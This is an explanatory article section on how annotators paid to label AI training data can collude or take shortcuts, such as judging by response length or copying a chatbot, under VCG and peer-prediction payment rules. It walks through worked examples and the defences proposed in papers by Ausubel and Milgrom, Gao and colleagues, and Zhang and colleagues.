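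The researchers compared the rules in simulations that used patterns from two real sets of labels. For judgments about chemical compounds, which had two possible answers, enforced agreement was the most sensitive rule that kept the stronger guarantee, even when the developer required equal numbers of each answer. The rounded peer truth serum did as well or better only when the two answers were almost equally common. For tweets with four possible labels, the rounded peer truth serum was the most sensitive rule with the stronger guarantee, but it was less sensitive than the original version.

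Another simulation had 50 workers doing 50 tasks each. The developer paid a fixed bonus to workers whose scores passed a threshold that about a quarter of scores would reach. With enforced agreement, this cost less than paying per point under any of the truthful rules tested, and it saved more when the developer wanted more effort. No real people took part, so the simulations can't show whether annotators would understand a rule that changes some of their answers at random.

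The guarantee also doesn't cover tournaments, where pay depends on beating other annotators. Annotators are scored by comparing their reports with one another's, so their scores are linked. A lie that makes an annotator less likely to reach any given score could still improve their rank if it lowers their rivals' scores.

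## Can annotators coordinate to beat the payment rule?

Annotators can coordinate to beat the payment rule, often without communicating. The proof that VCG makes people honest only covers participants acting alone, and two who exaggerate together can get the outcome they want without paying. Under peer payments, annotators who all judge by something obvious, such as which response is longer, can earn more than careful readers. Copying the same chatbot has a similar effect. Developers have defences, but the strongest ones need either some trusted answers or a good guess about what annotators are copying.

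### Two losers who win for nothing

In the earlier three-group example, model A is worth $6,000 to group 1, while model B is worth $4,000 to group 2 and $1,000 to group 3. If everyone is honest, A wins and group 1 pays $5,000. If groups 2 and 3 instead agree to each claim that B is worth $7,000, B wins by $14,000 to $6,000. VCG charges a group only if its report changes the outcome, and neither report does, because the other group's $7,000 is enough to beat A. Both groups get B for free, the developer collects nothing, and the model with the lower total value wins.

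Group 2 has to trust group 3 to keep its promise. If group 3 backs out and reports $1,000, B still wins, but group 2 owes $5,000 for a model worth $4,000 to it. Group 3 pays nothing either way, so it has no financial reason to keep its promise or break it.

*The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, by Ausubel and Milgrom, gives the standard analysis. In one of its examples, a government sells two spectrum licences. Bidder 1 will pay $2 billion for the pair but has no use for one alone, and bidders 2 and 3 would each pay $0.5 billion for a single licence. If everyone bids honestly, bidder 1 wins both licences and pays $1 billion. If bidders 2 and 3 each bid $2 billion instead, each wins a licence and pays nothing.

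Ausubel and Milgrom prove that losing bidders can't profit this way if every bidder treats the items as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never reduces demand for another. For example, if bidder 1 would pay $1 billion for either licence alone, the two colluders would owe $1 billion each for licences worth half that to them. A shared model is more like the pair of licences. Groups 2 and 3 can both use B, so they don't compete for it, and each group's exaggeration lowers the other's payment for B.

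### One participant under two names

Group 2 can also do this alone by registering a second account. If it claims through each account that B is worth $7,000, B wins and neither account changes the outcome by itself, so group 2 pays nothing. Even group 1, the rightful winner, can save money this way. If it opens two accounts and claims through each that A is worth $6,000, it gets A for free instead of paying $5,000.

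A group can lose money with this trick if both sides try it. Suppose groups 2 and 3 claim $7,000 each and group 1's two accounts claim $7,500 each. Model A wins by $15,000 to $14,000, but it would lose without either of group 1's accounts. Each account therefore owes $6,500, the difference between the opposing $14,000 and the other account's $7,500. Group 1 pays $13,000 in total for a model worth $6,000 to it.

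Ausubel and Milgrom show that using false names is also unprofitable if all bidders treat the items as substitutes. They consider VCG an elegant reference point but unlikely to be used in real auctions, partly because of these weaknesses. A company that trains a model for its own departments at least knows how many departments it has. A developer that sells influence to user groups over the internet would have to find out who is behind each account.

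Auctions that buy labels are also open to collusion. *Bidder collusion* (2006) finds that a cartel that can't control its members' bids can end all competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price one. The earlier auction, in which annotators asked for 15, 20 and 30 cents a comparison, shows why. If the 20-cent annotator agrees to ask for 30 cents, the cheapest annotator earns 30 cents instead of 20, and the two can share the difference. The partner can't profit by breaking the deal, because winning would mean asking for less than 15 cents and losing money. If the buyer instead paid winners what they asked for, the cheapest annotator would have to ask for nearly 30 cents to gain about as much, and the partner could profit by asking for slightly less.

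### Agreeing on an answer or on a shortcut

Rules that compare answers across tasks remove the reward for always picking the left-hand response. This reasoning does not cover always picking the longer response, because that answer changes from one comparison to the next. The table shows average results for the rules described earlier, assuming that length has nothing to do with quality and that the longer response is on the left in half of the comparisons.

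| Payment rule | Everyone reads carefully | Everyone picks left | Everyone picks the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with another annotator | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Matches on the same comparison minus matches on different ones | 0.18 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Kong's product of two batches | 0.03 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bonus-penalty payment | 0.37 | 0 | 0.67 |

All four rules pay more for judging by length than for careful reading, and judging by length also saves 20 cents' worth of effort. Under the rule that subtracts matches on different comparisons, an annotator who goes back to careful reading while the others still judge by length scores zero on average, so no one gains by switching back alone.

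A slightly informative shortcut is tempting even when everyone else is honest. If the longer response is better 60% of the time, an annotator who always picks it will match a careful reader on 56% of comparisons and score 0.06. Reading carefully earns 0.12 points more than the shortcut, so a point has to be worth $1.67 to cover the effort, instead of $1.11.

### Why a better formula doesn't help

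Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that the problem is general. In their model, students who grade one another's essays can agree on something superficial, such as formatting, without the effort of judging quality.

The theorem covers payment rules that use only the students' reports and require no advance knowledge of how those reports should be distributed. Suppose such a rule pays more when students report quality than when they report formatting. Suppose also that a second class has the statistics swapped, so that its students agree about formatting as often as the first class agreed about quality, and about quality as often as the first class agreed about formatting. The rule has to pay the same amounts for the same patterns of reports, so in the second class it pays more for reporting formatting. Therefore, no rule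 of this kind can guarantee that honest grading pays best. Even if both kinds of report earn the same, reporting formatting takes less effort because students don't have to do the reading.

The result shows only that such classes can exist. If careful readers nearly always agreed and superficial impressions varied, honest grading could still pay best. But the result undercuts proofs that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium, because those proofs generally assume that each person learns only one thing about each task.

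### Checking some answers and paying a flat rate for the rest

Gao and colleagues propose that a trusted grader check some of the essays. Students earn a reward for agreeing with the grader on those essays and a flat amount for the others. Their pay no longer depends on their classmates, so with enough checks honesty is a dominant strategy. A hybrid scheme would instead pay for agreement with classmates on the unchecked essays. Gao and colleagues prove that the hybrid needs at least as many checks to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee than dominance. The proof covers every peer payment they knew of that needs no advance knowledge of the reports, but it requires a symmetric scoring rule for payments that also use students' predictions.

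In the running example, suppose an annotator earns a point on a checked comparison for matching its trusted answer and loses a point for matching the trusted answer to a different comparison. Each point is worth $2. Careful readers score 0.30 points on average, and people who judge by length score zero.

With flat pay for unchecked comparisons, reading is worthwhile if the developer checks a third of all comparisons. In the hybrid, someone who starts reading while everyone else goes by length gains 60 cents on each checked comparison but gives up $1 on each unchecked one. The developer has to check 75% of the comparisons to make that switch worthwhile, and 68% to make honesty pay better than length for the group as a whole.

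Gao and colleagues assume that the rewards themselves cost nothing, which suits grades and points but not wages. They also assume a fixed reward for a checked answer, which Xu and colleagues criticise. In this example, if the developer raises that reward to $20 a point and leaves the peer payment at $2, it has to check about 3% of comparisons with flat pay and 17% with the hybrid. The hybrid becomes much more practical but still needs more checks than flat pay.

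The researchers had already used checks plus a flat reward in a large class over three years, and they report that it worked well. The equivalent for annotators is flat pay plus a bonus for gold questions, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

A developer can also use a few checks to motivate more people by arranging them in layers. Gao and colleagues describe a design by de Alfaro and others in which trusted graders check only the top layer of students, and each lower layer earns rewards for agreeing with the layer above. The checks give the top layer a reason to read, which gives the next layer a reason to do the same, and so on. The design works only if students know which layer they are in.

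### Random partners and the size of a ring

Matching annotators at random, as the image-labelling game did to prevent collusion, makes a small conspiracy unprofitable because its members are rarely paired with one another. Suppose several annotators agree to pick the left-hand response whenever the prompt has an even number of words. Under the rule that subtracts matches on different comparisons, they score 0.50 when paired with one another and zero when paired with a careful annotator.

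If a point is worth $2 and partners are random, a ring of six in a team of 40, or 48 in a team of 400, is large enough for its members to earn more by following their secret rule than by reading. One person with six accounts would do just as well as six friends. Raising everyone's pay helps, but once about 26% of annotators follow the secret rule, they earn more than they would by reading, however much a point is worth.

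Annotators who judge responses by length don't need to coordinate, because six people who each decide to do this on their own earn as much as six who planned it together.

### Payments designed to resist collusion

Theorists have tried to make dishonest agreements unstable or badly paid. According to Kong and colleagues, Jurca and Faltings used a computer to search for payments that make honesty the only equilibrium in most situations, provided everyone uses the same fixed strategy. These payments are hard to explain because they don't follow a simple formula. Payments with a similar aim also didn't make players honest in the candy game.

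It also matters when annotators can coordinate. If they can do so only before they see their tasks, they have to agree on a general plan. Jurca and Faltings show that if they can share information afterwards, there is always more than one equilibrium, even when members of the group don't pay each other.

In Kong and Schoenebeck's Disagreement Mechanism, each person gives an answer and predicts the others' answers. The payments reward individuals for agreeing, but the total paid to the group rises with the disagreement between people who give different answers. People who know one another's plans can each earn more by agreeing, but this shrinks the total. Honesty then pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except those in which they all swap their answers in the same way.

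This defence doesn't cover annotators who judge by length, because the proof compares only strategies based on the one private observation each annotator makes. If annotators can observe both length and quality, the argument of Gao and colleagues applies again.

### A few saboteurs

Some annotators may not care about the money. A competitor might want to spoil the data, or activists might want to push the model in one direction. Such annotators can also weaken others' incentive to be honest, because anyone paired with one of them may earn more by lying.

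*Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) models a crowd in which a fixed share of annotators can see one another's observations and submit whatever they like, while the rest try to maximise their pay. The developer pays each annotator according to how much their answers reveal about other people's. To estimate this, the developer compares the annotator with each colleague on a separate batch of tasks, then uses a robust learning algorithm that can recover the honest pattern even if a small share of the batches is corrupt. As the batches grow, the colluding annotators' influence on honest annotators' pay shrinks towards zero.

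The proof requires that saboteurs make up less than 1 in 900 of the crowd. The payment rule can use other learning algorithms, and a better one would raise that limit. Schoenebeck and colleagues also analyse a simpler rule that compares each annotator with one random colleague. This rule has no such limit, but the possible gain from lying rises with the saboteurs' share of the crowd, to about four times that share. In the running example, honest readers score 0.18 on the same scale, so when saboteurs reach about 4.5%, the possible gain is as large as the honest score and the guarantee is no longer useful.

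Both results also assume that the other annotators have only one observation per task, so neither covers a crowd that judges by length to save time. Schoenebeck and colleagues leave detecting and punishing saboteurs to future work.

### Annotators who learn from their pay

Few annotators would work out an equilibrium. They are more likely to try something and keep doing it if it pays. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* proves that people who learn from past rewards, using any of a broad family of learning methods, converge to honesty under the Correlated Agreement rule. This is encouraging because they don't need to understand the rule.

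But learning from pay leads people towards whatever pays best at the time. In the team of 40 with $2 points, an annotator who experiments will find that reading pays better if four colleagues go by length, but going by length pays better if five do. A team that starts out careful could stay that way, while one with a few more shortcut-takers could drift towards going by length.

### Coordinating through a chatbot

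Some crowd workers already use chatbots, as described earlier, and those who paste their tasks into the same one will give matching answers even if they have never met. If two annotators copy a chatbot that always gives the same answer to the same question, and it answers left and right equally often, they match on every comparison they share and on half of those they don't. Their score is 0.50, compared with 0.18 for two careful readers.

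Copying a chatbot is also more tempting than going by length, because the chatbot's answers can be good. Suppose it picks the better response 80% of the time, as careful readers do, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. The first annotator to copy it matches careful colleagues 68% of the time and scores 0.18, the same as a careful reader, but saves 20 cents' worth of effort. Careful reading is then no longer an equilibrium, however much a point is worth. If the chatbot is right only 70% of the time, the copier scores 0.12, and careful reading pays better only if a point is worth more than $3.33.

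The labels may be accurate, but the developer could have got them from the chatbot itself for less than a cent each.

### Scoring what the chatbot doesn't supply

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to remove the reward for copying a chatbot. The developer has a chatbot label the tasks too, groups the tasks by its answers, and applies the Correlated Agreement rule within each group. Two people who copied that chatbot will both say "left" on every comparison in the "left" group. They match as often on different comparisons as on the same one, so they score zero.

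Careful readers still earn something because they notice things the chatbot missed. The table shows average scores if the chatbots and the readers are each right 80% of the time.

| Who is compared | Ordinary score | Score after sorting by the chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful readers | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| A careful reader and a copier | 0.18 | 0 |
| Two copiers of the developer's chatbot | 0.50 | 0 |
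| Two copiers of another chatbot that agrees with it 90% of the time | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The last row shows that the result depends heavily on the developer guessing which chatbot the copiers use. When they use a slightly different one, they depart from the developer's labels in the same ways. The payment rule rewards this agreement as if it were human insight, so the copiers again earn more than careful readers.

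Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first holds against any form of cheating, up to a small error, but it requires the developer's labels to account for nearly all the links between the copiers' answers, and between those answers and the truth. The second requires only that, after sorting, two human readers' answers are more closely related than two copiers' answers or a copier's and a reader's. The second guarantee covers simple cheats, such as reading some tasks and copying or guessing the rest. It doesn't cover someone who reads every comment and reports it as toxic if either they or the chatbot rated it toxic.

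They tested these conditions on labels of 3,459 social media comments and on 10,461 comparisons of AI responses, using five language models including GPT-4. The strict condition generally failed. Even separate answers from the same model remained related after sorting. The weaker condition generally held when the developer used the same model as the copiers.

The researchers then replaced some of the workers in the data with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or usually gave the most common answer. Each type made up between 0% and 20% of the workers. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original worker would outscore a randomly chosen cheater, so 50% is chance level. In the worst tenth of trials, the method scored below the figure in brackets.

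| Method | Comparisons of AI responses | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 65% (40%) | 60% (40%) |
| Correlated Agreement | 70% (43%) | 89% (83%) |
| Estimating reliability from everyone's labels | 68% (41%) | 85% (79%) |
| Correlated Agreement after sorting by GPT-4's answers | 85% (77%) | 91% (87%) |

Sorting made a large difference for comparisons of AI responses, the task closest to RLHF, but only a small one for toxic comments. The older methods often did better when the crowd contained no copiers. Labels from the developer for half of the tasks were usually enough to beat ordinary Correlated Agreement.

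The test favoured the method in one respect, because the developer's labels and the copiers' answers both came from GPT-4. For a developer who doesn't know which model annotators use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with each likely model and keeping the lowest. The test also involved no payments, so it shows only how well the scores identify cheaters, not whether they would stop people copying.

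The same sorting works for any shortcut the developer can anticipate and observe. To stop annotators going by length, the developer could compare their answers only across tasks where the longer response is on the same side. People who always pick the longer response would score zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Gao and colleagues, which concerns payment rules that use only annotators' reports.

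Better chatbots make the method more expensive. If the chatbot in the example were right 95% of the time, two careful readers would score only 0.03 after sorting, because they would rarely notice anything useful that it had missed. A point would have to be worth about $5.85 to make reading worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues warn that if chatbots far surpass people at a task, the method may reward people for sharing the same mistakes. They therefore recommend it mainly for subjective questions and tasks where human experts still set the standard. They also leave open how to treat an annotator who asks a chatbot to check a fact but still reads both responses and decides independently.
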